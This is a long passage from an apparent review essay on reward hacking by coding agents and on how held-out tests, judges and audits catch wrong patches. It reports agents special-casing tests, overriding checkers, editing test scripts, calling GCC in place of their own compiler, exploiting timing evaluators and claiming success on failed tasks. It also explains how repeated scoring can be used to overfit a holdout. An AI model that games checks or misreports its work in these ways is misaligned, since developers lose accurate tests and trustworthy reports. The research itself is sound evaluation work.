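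Many coding models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) explains that if the score comes from tests that accept a wrong patch, training rewards the wrong behaviour. A model could therefore already tend to satisfy tests by whatever means work before a developer runs it in a loop.

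In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that it could game. Its cheating rate on ImpossibleBench's contest problems rose from 3% to 38%. Khursheed and colleagues had trained some versions beforehand to follow a set of principles, including a rule never to game an evaluation, but those versions still learned to cheat on the coding tasks.

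Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in four other open models. In one version of their experiment, where the prompt described the loopholes, training raised the models' scores on the flawed check while their scores on a stricter check stayed near zero. Forbidding the shortcuts in the prompt delayed and reduced the behaviour but didn't prevent it.

Models that learn one shortcut in training can go on to use different ones. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned during training to override the program that checked their answers. On HumanEval, they wrote special cases for the visible tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of special-casing rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to override a checker.

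These experiments show that training can instil a habit of exploiting loopholes. They do not show how much training contributes to that habit in commercial agents, because they used fairly small models and deliberately left loopholes open. A comparison of larger models also suggests that training can have this effect. Thaman found an exploit rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which were trained from the same base model. Reinforcement learning played a much larger part in training R1-Zero, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

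At least one developer has seen this problem in its own training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that agents in early experiments tended to hack their rewards, sometimes by finding published fixes instead of working out their own. The developers removed later versions of the code from each task's history and set another agent to search for exploits. That agent found many exploits they had not seen during training, and they kept repairing the environments until it could find no more.

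## What held-out validation can and cannot do

Chen and colleagues could tell that a perfect public score was worthless because they had kept a second set of answers hidden from the agents. Held-out tests can expose misleading scores for programs in the same way, but the value of a result depends on when someone runs the tests and who receives the results.

### Measurement, gate or signal

A developer can use a held-out suite as a *measurement*, a *gate* or a *signal*. When it is a measurement, the developer runs it after the agent has finished and changes nothing in response, as in SpecBench and the repair experiments with two suites. When it is a gate, it runs whenever a program passes the visible tests, and the controller accepts the program only if it passes the held-out tests too. When it is a signal, the agent receives the results and uses them to continue working.

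Once held-out results go back to the agent, the held-out tests become visible tests, even if the agent can't read their source code, as in *Building to the Test*. The two-walk sorter from the opening example passes its three visible lists and 18 of the 24 held-out orderings of four numbers. If the agent learns that the function fails on [4, 3, 2, 1], it can add a third walk. The function then passes all 24 orderings, which closes the 25-point gap between visible and held-out results. The feedback has improved the function, but it still can't sort five numbers in descending order, and none of the tests can now reveal that.

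A gate leaks less information, but it still leaks some if the controller retries after a failure. A developer can also turn a measurement into a gate unintentionally, for example by running five agents and keeping the program with the best held-out score.

### What a hundred random guesses can do

Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, each decided by a coin flip. Nobody can predict them, so any method will be right about half the time on new labels. An agent submits a random list of 1,000 guesses, receives its score, and repeats this 100 times.

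The scores cluster around 50% and differ from it by about 1.3 points on average. If the agent reverses every answer in a list that scores 48.7%, the list then scores 51.3%. After reversing all the lists that scored below 50%, the agent has 100 lists that score about 51.3% on average.

The agent then takes a majority vote on each label. An average of 51.3 of the 100 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is right on about 60% of the labels. A list of guesses written in advance would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring that high. The same method is right 50% of the time on fresh labels.

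| Lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote, same labels | Majority vote, fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 53% | 55% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% | 50% |

Choosing the best single list is another case of the winner's curse. With *k* lists and *n* labels, its false advantage grows slowly, at about the rate of √(log *k*/*n*). The vote produces a much larger false advantage because it combines information from every earlier score. That advantage is roughly √(*k*/*n*)/π while it remains small, so four times as many submissions double it.

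The example adapts an attack that Blum and Hardt describe in *The Ladder* (2015). Their version discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. They tried it on a simulated contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score kept improving, but the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of an analyst building a classifier from 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label looked similar in the training data and the held-out data, then combined 500 of them. Selecting variables this way is common and looks careful. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy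 was 50%.

The coin-flip task in BaitBench gave agents a chance to overfit to the public labels in practice. Prasad and colleagues report that in runs the judges classified as gaming, median accuracy was 25 points higher on the public labels than on the hidden ones, compared with half a point in the other runs. Those agents could open the file of public labels, so they didn't need a hundred submissions to overfit.

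### Why answers that build on answers are worse

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares two ways of asking *m* questions of one dataset. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the amount of data needed for accurate answers grows with the logarithm of *m*. If each question can depend on earlier answers, and the analyst receives exact averages, the data needed can grow in proportion to *m*. Going from 100 questions to 200 requires about 15% more data in the first case and can require twice as much in the second. A single adaptive step is enough to cause the problem. In the coin-flip example, the agent could have written all 100 lists beforehand, and only the final vote used the scores.

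A counting argument in the 2015 paper also applies to a gate. Let β be the chance that a particular wrong program passes a randomly drawn suite. An agent's next program depends on the answers it has received, so each possible history of answers leads to one program. The chance that the next program is wrong and passes is therefore at most β times the number of possible histories.

SpecBench's SQL database has 11 held-out tests. If a controller used them as a gate and an agent had failed three times, the number of possible histories would depend on what the gate had returned:

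| Returned after each failure | Possible histories before the fourth attempt |
|---|---|
| Only "fail" | 1 |
| The number of tests passed | 1,331 |
| Which tests failed | About 8.6 billion |

If the gate returns only "fail", every agent that reaches its fourth attempt has seen the same three responses, so they can't steer it toward this particular suite. The gate still becomes less reliable with use, because each attempt gives a wrong program another chance to pass. If β is 1%, the risk over 20 attempts is at most 20%, which is no worse than testing 20 programs chosen in advance.

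These are upper limits, and most of the 8.6 billion histories would never occur. The argument also does not cover a flaw that every suite of the same kind would miss. For a program with such a flaw, β is close to 1, and even the first attempt passes.

### Giving away less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score, rounded, only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. In the coin-flip attack, most submissions would return no new score, so the agent would have little to combine. The error in the reported best score grows at most with the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*, instead of with √(*k*/*n*).

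They also give a version that sets its own margin from the data. If it were applied to a test suite of any size, an agent that fixed exactly one more test would see no change in its reported score. To see a change, the agent would have to fix two tests without breaking any.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues call Thresholdout, compares a program's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst gets the training score and learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the held-out score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the mechanism stops answering. The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique that ensures changing any one record barely affects the answers. In the simulation with 10,000 useless variables, Thresholdout kept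 the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

A coding loop could easily break the conditions that both remedies depend on. The Ladder's usual form assumes that each contestant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a controller that starts 20 agents should make them share one best score. Thresholdout works only if nobody can reach the held-out data another way. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that no efficient method can protect held-out data against more than about *n*² arbitrary questions. The Ladder avoids this limit only because it tracks just the best score.

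The guarantees also require far more data than most test suites contain. Blum and Hardt's formula requires more than 4,000 tests to keep the reported best score within 20 points of the true score after 100 submissions, with 95% confidence. About 100 tests would be enough if the 100 programs were fixed in advance. The 4,000 figure is a worst case, and Hardt later improved the rate with a randomised version, but 11 tests are far too few for either version.

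### Test suites are not random samples

All of this theory assumes that the held-out cases are independent random draws from the situations the program will face. A machine-learning dataset can come close to that, but a test suite usually doesn't, because developers choose each test for a reason. They write several tests for one feature and none for another, and they include rare inputs deliberately.

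The theory is also about average accuracy. Being right 99% of the time may be very good for a classifier, but it isn't enough for a sorting function, which has to be correct on every input.

Tests can also reveal more than coin-flip labels, which carry one bit each. A failure message that includes the input and the expected output can give an agent enough to write a special case for that test. An agent that receives such messages could therefore overfit to a suite much faster than in the coin-flip example.

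*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared human contestants' public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of one contest with 1,785 valid submissions and got almost the same results as the ordinary method. They suggest that contestants who use the public score only to see whether they have beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that Kaggle's final scores often reveal significant overfitting, but the meta-analysis is later and much broader, and seems the better guide to what usually happens.

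It may not carry over to agents, though. Kaggle contestants know that a different dataset will decide the prize, so overfitting the public score hurts them. An agent in a loop often faces no second evaluation, and it can submit many more times. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends that contests base the final evaluation only on examples whose accuracy was never reported to contestants, and this is the safest rule for agents too.

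### A benchmark where held-out tests added little

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests with two other ways of catching agents that game their tests. It used 154 hard programming-contest problems and gave each agent a folder with the problem, the visible tests and the script that ran them. The agent had ten minutes and could edit any file. The held-out suite was a random 30% of the original tests, up to ten.

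They tested Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besides running the held-out tests, they looked for edits to the test files and asked language models to judge the finished programs. A person reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

In nine of the problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On the other 145, the paper's percentages imply that the three agents wrote about 276 programs that passed the visible tests. Only nine of those failed a held-out test. Three more, all written by Claude Code, passed every test but were not general solutions, because they used rules that happened to work on the available tests.

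Across all 154 problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones. Seven were cases of gaming, and three used shortcuts of the kind just described. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Gabor and colleagues count these four as false alarms, which makes sense if the held-out tests are meant to detect gaming. For a developer deciding whether to accept a program, rejecting them was correct, because all four were wrong.

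Looking for edited files did worse. It flagged six cases. In one, Gemini changed the test script, but its program was correct anyway. In the other five, Gemini deleted the script after passing, apparently to tidy up, and this had no effect on the scores.

SpecBench's held-out tests exposed gaps of tens of points, and Smith and colleagues found a typical gap of 25 points in repaired student programs. The difference probably comes mainly from how the researchers chose the held-out tests. A random 30% of one suite contains the same kinds of test as the other 70%, so it can catch a program that memorised particular inputs but misses whatever the whole suite leaves out. SpecBench's held-out tests are of a different kind from its visible ones, so they can expose a program whose parts don't work together, even if the agent never tried to fit the tests.

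The visible tests in EvilGenie were also fairly demanding. Claude Code used shortcut rules on about 30 of the 145 problems, but 24 of those programs failed the visible tests. A completion check would already have rejected them, leaving few for held-out tests to catch. The result is therefore evidence that holding out a random part of a decent test suite adds little, but not that held-out tests in general add little.

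### A model judge as a second check

The LLM judges in EvilGenie read the problem and the finished program but not the tests. On the 145 clear problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet made no known mistakes, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On the nine flawed problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two of the cases that people had classified as gaming. Because it couldn't see the tests, it mistook programs written to match a wrong test for ordinary errors.

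These numbers are less impressive than they look. The comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and Gabor and colleagues assumed, apart from some spot checks, that programs nobody had flagged were clean. They also expect judges to do worse on larger projects, and cite ImpossibleBench, which found this. The false-alarm rate was 1% on these contest problems, compared with 4.6% on the more complex tasks in a study of GPT-5 by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

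More importantly, the judge was looking for gaming, so it was right to call a slow or incomplete program a legitimate attempt even though the program was wrong. Held-out tests check for correctness instead. They also cost less to run, and a comment in the code can't change their results. Gabor and colleagues suggest running them first to reduce the number of programs a judge has to read.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove they are accurate. The two judges in BaitBench agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third model from an unrelated family agreed with each of them about as often. But they could see the hidden scores, which made many cases easy. On the coin-flip task, one judge classified 11.7% of runs as gaming and the other 21.0%.

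### Hidden tests for a customer-service agent

Test-Driven Agent Definition, the system in which one agent writes the tests and another revises a prompt, hides 30% to 60% of the tests from the second agent. For each rule in a specification, the test writer makes the most direct test visible and holds back variants, such as a paraphrased request or an order exactly at the refund limit. The visible tests are read-only. The hidden tests are kept in storage that the second agent's container can never access, and a separate container runs them afterwards.

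Rehan ran this three times on each of four specifications, then changed the specifications and repeated it:

| | Original specifications | Changed specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed all visible tests | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Hidden tests passed in those runs | 97% | 78% |
| Gap | 3 points | 22 points |

Every run in the last two rows had a perfect visible score, so without the hidden tests a developer could not have told that the second batch was worse. For the changed customer-service specification, the hidden pass rate averaged only 62.5%. The agents mostly preserved the behaviour that the change should not have affected, passing 97% of a separate set of hidden tests for those rules.

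It isn't clear how much of the 22 points comes from overfitting. In some unsuccessful runs, the generated tests contradicted each other, so each fix for one test broke another. For example, a vague specification could lead to one test that expects the agent to ask what "top customers" means and another that expects it to answer at once. The hidden suites came from the same test writer and may contain similar mistakes, so a solution can fail a hidden test because the test is wrong.

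### Playtests that look for untested rules

In Lee, Jeong and colleagues' *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), coding agents build complete computer games from 100 long design documents. The evaluators turn each document into a list of rules and their dependencies, which they withhold while the agent builds the first version. They then check the game by reading its code, replaying fixed inputs, and running a bot that chooses its moves based on what happens.

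Ordinary play leaves most rules untested. In one comparison, a bot that started each game normally and tried to finish it produced enough evidence to judge 40.5% of the rules. A second ordinary playthrough added 0.5 percentage points, while an adversarial playtest with the same budget added 8.0 points. For each rule still unjudged, the adversarial playtest put the game into the situation the rule required, then played on using only a player's controls.

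These figures count rules that the bot could judge, whether or not the game obeyed them, so they don't mean that adversarial testing found 16 times as many faults. More than half of the rules remained unjudged. Still, the comparison shows that repeating even a well-designed check adds very little if it reaches the same parts of a program each time.

Running the games also caught faults that a model reading the code had missed. Lee and colleagues examined 2,185 rules for which the playtest gave a clear result. The games broke 560 of them, and the code-reading model had given full marks to 162 of those. In one card game, for instance, the code seemed to limit the deck's size, but a player could collect a new card without giving one up.

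Lee and colleagues also used the withheld rules to give agents feedback. Over two rounds of revision on 50 large games, one group of agents received detailed results from all three checks, while another received a general review based on the design document and the code. The first group's final score averaged 74.3 out of 100, compared with 67.0 for the second.

The same list of rules supplied the detailed feedback and the final score, so it was no longer held out for the group that received that feedback, and only for that group. This may explain part of the 7.3-point difference, but some of the repairs were plainly real. One design required the hull's strength to drop to zero when the oxygen ran out. The game still showed the hull at 100 after the general review, but showed zero after the detailed feedback. Giving up a held-out check can be worthwhile if it fixes the program, as long as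 nobody still treats the score as independent.

### What it costs to keep a check independent

Independent tests take effort to produce, and it takes many of them to show that a program rarely fails. If a program passes 11 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests. The agent also can't learn from tests that are held back, and on SpecBench's SQL database, making tests of combined features visible greatly reduced the gap.

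Language models make tests much cheaper to write. Rehan's whole process typically cost $2 to $3 and took 30 to 60 minutes for each version of a specification. But a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the tests, the prompts and the faulty variants, and also ran the finished assistant. Separate sessions stop one agent from passing the answers to another, but the model could still misread the same sentence in the same way in each session.

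Some blind spots are predictable. Rehan found that the test writer avoided producing truly hostile or profane messages, apparently because of its safety training, even for an assistant that was supposed to detect abuse. Both the visible and the hidden suites would lack those messages, so comparing their results would not reveal the omission. Rehan recommends that people write such tests. The same probably applies wherever a mistake would be serious and the specification is ambiguous.

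A developer also has to decide what happens when a program fails the gate. Stopping to ask a person to look keeps the hidden suite intact and allows for the possibility that the test is at fault, but it loses some of the time the loop was supposed to save. Starting again with no information beyond "fail" uses up the suite slowly and doesn't help the agent, which may well submit the same mistake if it restarts from its old files.

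Showing the agent the hidden tests it failed gives it the best chance of fixing the program. Rehan suggests doing this in real deployments and running the loop again. The developer then needs new hidden tests that check different things from the old ones before the next decision.

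## What real repositories and long projects show

Researchers created most of the tasks described so far specifically for their experiments. SWE-bench instead uses bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the tests the projects' developers added when resolving them. The agent receives the report or request and the project's code, then writes a patch without seeing those tests. The most widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that software engineers screened for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

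Because the agent never sees the tests, a wrong patch that passes them is usually an ordinary mistake that the tests missed, not the product of repeated attempts to pass them. Audits of such patches can show how many wrong programs a realistic check accepts but, like the GenProg audits, they can't show whether a longer loop makes the problem worse.

### Patches that pass but are wrong

Several audits have applied stricter checks to patches that passed SWE-bench Verified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran further tests on 877 patches from three agents. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write new tests for 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) had project maintainers decide whether they would accept 265 passing patches.

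| Judge | Passing patches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The project's full test suite | 877 | 7.8% failed |
| Tests comparing each patch with the developers' fix | 877 | 29.6% behaved differently |
| New tests written by GPT-5 | 11,041 | 19.8% failed |
| Project maintainers | 265 | Roughly half unacceptable, after an adjustment for inconsistent judgements |

The 7.8% was the easiest to find. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When Wang and colleagues also ran the rest of the project's tests, they found that 68 patches had broken something else.

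To find faults that no developer had tested for, Wang and colleagues asked a language model to write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' fix, or the reverse. The tests exposed different behaviour in 260 patches, 215 of which had passed the full suite. A patch can behave differently from the developers' fix and still be correct. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the bug reports didn't specify what the program should do where the patches differed. In one case, the reported bug was that saving a figure crashed the program. Both patches stopped the crash, but only the developers' version could still reach the figure's drawing canvas after reloading it.

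From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches are wrong, counting every undecided patch as correct. If all of those were wrong, the figure would be about 31%. The true figure could be between the two, or higher if both sets of tests missed faults.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something unrelated. SymPy, a mathematics library, raised an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. One agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever a particular option was off. This removed the false errors along with the correct ones, much as GenProg had "fixed" libtiff by removing its overflow check.

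Yu and colleagues looked for faults more aggressively. They had GPT-5 write tests for the code around each fix, then write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write tests to reject those patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task, 25 patches crashed if a database password was a number, which the original test missed because it tried only text.

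Their results also favour mutation testing over coverage. Tests aimed at lines that no test had reached raised the number of tasks with at least one rejected patch from 190 to 198. Adding the tests based on wrong patches raised it to 251.

Some of the new tests were too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks where a test required some incidental detail of the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15%, which is the safer figure. Yu and colleagues also report a "false-negative rate" of 10.6%, but Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of good patches that the tests rejected.

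An earlier set of extra tests, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so a low count of wrong patches may mean only that the auditors' tests were weak. UTBoost also found that the benchmark's software misread some test logs. Wu and colleagues report that correcting this alone changed the result for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified. GenProg's developers had made the same kind of mistake more than a decade earlier.

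### What maintainers turn down

METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review patches for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Some of the patches were human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

METR treats that 68% as the most any author could expect, so a model whose patches earn 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

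Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Maintainers turned down others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Those patches may do what the task setter wanted, so "roughly half" isn't an estimate of how many are wrong. METR found that GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and that most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality.

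The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model it tested is now more than a year old.

Experts can disagree even about whether a patch is correct, so their judgement is a noisy standard. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches from older repair tools. Each patch received five judgements, which were unanimous for 118 patches.

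### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single bug in a SymPy function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

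OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would be defective.

METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task. This looks very different from OpenAI's result, but both can be right. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test *could* reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers reviewed particular patches, many of which may have been wrong anyway. METR's sample was also small and came from only three projects.

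An overly strict test can lower an agent's score, and in a loop it can also make the agent keep editing a program that is already correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. If that test were the completion check, the loop could end only with a program that violated the instructions, as in ImpossibleBench.

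OpenAI also found that some passes came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced the parameter. Even hidden tests are a poor held-out check if the agent has seen the project's later code in training.

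### The newer benchmark has both faults

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Hyrax (2026) dates to 8 July 2026. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. In one review of those tasks, Codex agents assessed them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, with five software engineers assigned to each task, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

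The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%. This fault matters most for accepting wrong solutions, and the agents seem to have overlooked more than half of the cases the engineers noticed.

An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, examined 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task required that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. OpenAI's filter probably missed many such tasks because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few failures. On 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered agents' scores by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than the 14.6 points on SWE-bench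 Verified, so even hard tasks can have lenient tests.

It is difficult to make tests reject more wrong patches without also rejecting more correct ones, especially when a language model writes the tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates generated tests on 619 tasks, using more than 82,000 patches that the original benchmarks had marked right or wrong. A good suite should detect the original bug, reject every wrong patch and accept every correct one. Wu and colleagues report that the best setup detected the bug on 59.3% of tasks but met all three requirements on only 9.2%. Some of the right and wrong labels are doubtful because they come from benchmark tests like the ones OpenAI criticised.

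### Passes reached by trial and error

Two patches can pass the same tests after very different runs. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,136 passing runs by one agent, OpenHands, with eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They scored each run on how closely it resembled other passing runs on the same task and on whether the agent explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. They call a low-scoring run a "Lucky Pass". In such runs, the agent might retry blindly, break and repair the same code, or never verify its work.

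By this measure, 10.7% of the passes were lucky, and the share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across the models. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because Sahoo and colleagues derived it from one scoring formula and applied it to another. A sensible approach could also score badly because it differs from the others.

The score doesn't measure whether a patch is correct. Sahoo and colleagues describe lucky runs as reaching correct patches, but their only evidence is that the patches passed. Running Yu and colleagues' stronger tests on all the passing patches could show whether those from lucky runs are wrong more often than the rest.

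A study by Wu and colleagues addresses repetition more directly. Language models wrote patches for 449 real tasks, then revised them using the results of generated tests. The benchmark's own tests stayed hidden.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the visible tests before revision | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Passed the visible tests after revision | 251 | 198 |
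| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

The overall rates rose by only three or four points. Revision gave each model 22 more passing patches, but the number of passing patches that were wrong rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. Wrong patches therefore made up about 60% of the net increase, compared with a fifth to a third of the patches that passed at first.

This fits the prediction that late acceptances are less trustworthy than early ones. The tasks still failing before revision were presumably harder, and the feedback may also have led the models to fit the visible tests. The figures can't separate these two possible causes. Revision did produce eight or nine more correct patches for each model.

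### How sixteen agents built a compiler

Carlini's C compiler is the best-documented long project of this kind. Like the original Ralph loop, his script kept restarting Claude with no completion check. Each of the 16 agents worked on its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a job by adding a text file to a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. When it finished, it merged its changes with theirs. No agent managed the rest, and most took on the next obvious problem.

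The agents used tests to guide their work, but not to decide when it was finished. They started with existing compiler test suites. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, they used it to build real programs, such as the databases SQLite and Redis.

Compiling the Linux kernel is one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, a long-established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug did not involve the selected files. If it failed, the agent could narrow the selection until it found the fault. This gave each agent a different bug to work on.

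Carlini kept improving the tests as he noticed new kinds of mistakes. Near the end, agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic tests to block such changes.

After two weeks and just under $20,000, the compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. Carlini acknowledged that some projects wouldn't compile, and that the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisation switched off. He had tried hard to fix several of the faults, but new features and fixes frequently broke something else. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

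### The fault that its tests could not reveal

When Zhao and colleagues ran the compiler on SpecBench, nearly all of its 14.5-point gap came from accepting invalid programs. On valid programs, it passed more than 97% of the held-out tests that combined features.

The real projects that the agents went on to build were unlikely to reveal this fault, since SQLite, Redis and Linux are all valid programs. Carlini could easily have exposed it by giving some deliberately broken code to both the agents' compiler and GCC, which rejects invalid programs and which he was already using for comparison.

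Zhao and colleagues describe the project differently from Carlini:

| | Carlini | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 lines | 186,000 lines |
| GCC's "torture" test suite | 99% passed | All passed |
| Tests that guided the work | Several suites and many real projects | Only the torture suite |
| People's role | "without active human intervention" | "continuous human supervision" |

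The first two differences may reflect a later version of the compiler, because Carlini planned to let Claude continue working on it. His first-hand account is the better source on the tests. Both descriptions of the supervision are partly right. The agents chose their own work and nobody sat with them, but a person watched for mistakes and revised the tests.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment, so the case provides little evidence about what would happen if an expert reviewed the code as the agents wrote it. This limits how well the case supports Zhao and colleagues' argument that careful human guidance doesn't prevent reward hacking.

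Carlini's compiler is also a single success that he chose to write about, and he works for the company that makes the model. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Failed projects mostly go unreported, so published cases like this can't show how often a long loop produces good software.

### Long searches that exploited their evaluator

Carlini's agents also passed one of their checks by relying on GCC, an existing compiler. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts with 16-bit code that must fit within 32 kilobytes, but their compiler's version took up more than 60. The agents never solved this, so their compiler calls GCC for that stage. Carlini writes that Claude "simply cheats here".

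This would have passed a check that tested only whether Linux starts, even though the compiler was supposed to depend on no other software. Carlini's compiler does nearly all of the compiling itself, whereas the lookup-table "compiler" in SpecBench, which also relied on GCC, was useless on any new program.

Searches that aim for a higher score have produced exploits too. In Zhao and colleagues' 100-step searches for faster GPU kernels, a single edit was sometimes enough, such as changing the numerical precision of the whole program. That edit can speed up the calculation being timed, but it also affects everything else the program computes. By their broad definition, the rate of reward hacking was 81% for Gemini 3 Pro, 84% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate but the largest average difference between apparent and real improvement, so a model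 that reward hacks less often may still inflate its measured improvement more.

People found each of these exploits by running a second evaluation or examining the code. Exploits stay hidden when nobody rechecks a search, so the number of published cases is a poor guide to how common exploits are.

### Agents that report success either way

A developer who doesn't read the code may rely on the agent's own report that it has finished. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test how well a coding agent could run parts of a simulated company. The company used Odoo, a real business program that handles orders, stock and staff. The agent received a request and a set of rules, and wrote code to carry out the request. A separate program then compared the company's database with the correct result.

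The agent did well on easy requests. On harder ones it made serious mistakes, yet it "almost always reported success". When told to buy only from American suppliers, it ignored the country listed for each supplier and looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the company's name. In another case, the rules required an employee's days off to be consecutive, but the agent scheduled separate days and reported the task complete.

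Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the agent judged its work by the only feedback it had. Code with a wrong field name produces an error message, but an order to the wrong supplier goes through without one. The agent fixed the errors it could see and took their absence as a sign that the job was done. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it, which they could have done by adding warnings about broken rules. They also don't say how many false reports there were.

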